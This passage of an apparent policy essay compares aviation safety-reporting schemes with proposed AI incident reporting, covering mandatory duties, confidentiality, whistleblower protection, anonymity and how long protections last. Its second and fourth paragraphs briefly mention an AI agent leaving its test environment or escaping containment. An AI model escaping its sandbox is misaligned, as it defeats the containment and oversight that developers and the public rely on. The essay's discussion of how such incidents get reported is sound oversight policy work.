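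Reports in Denmark rose 65-fold because controllers became far more likely to report events they would previously have kept to themselves, not because flying became 65 times more dangerous. This is strong evidence that changing the rules can make people more candid. It does not show how much of the rise came from the promise of confidentiality alone, because the duty to report began at the same time.

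The Danish combination suggests that AI companies should have a duty to report incidents and receive protection in exchange. The federal measures of late 2026 offer protection for reports but leave reporting voluntary. A company could therefore report only the incidents that others are likely to discover and gain some protection for those.

Aviation reporting systems also protect individuals, whereas the AI proposals mostly protect companies. An air traffic controller can report a mistake without asking an employer's lawyers, but an engineer who sees an AI agent leave its test environment may need permission from managers who would prefer to keep it quiet. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks. A confidential channel for engineers to report near misses would be closer to the aviation model.

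Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation. A report about an unnamed pilot's mistake could describe any of hundreds of thousands of people, but so few companies develop frontier models that readers could often guess which one a report was about. NIST, the NSA and CISA could publish patterns across many reports, but they would have to leave out some of the detail that makes individual cases useful to other engineers.

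The FAA's exclusion of crimes and accidents sets a useful limit. Under a similar rule, a company could report without fear of a penalty that an agent had escaped but harmed nobody. It would still have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but regulators could penalise it and the victim could sue. Companies would have the most protection for events that harm no outsiders, which are also the events outsiders are least likely to discover.

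Protection also has to last long enough for people to trust it. The FAA's promise has been in place for decades, whereas the December memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage reporting. If the protection ends with that period, a company that reports a breach shortly before the deadline cannot be sure how a regulator will use the report afterwards.
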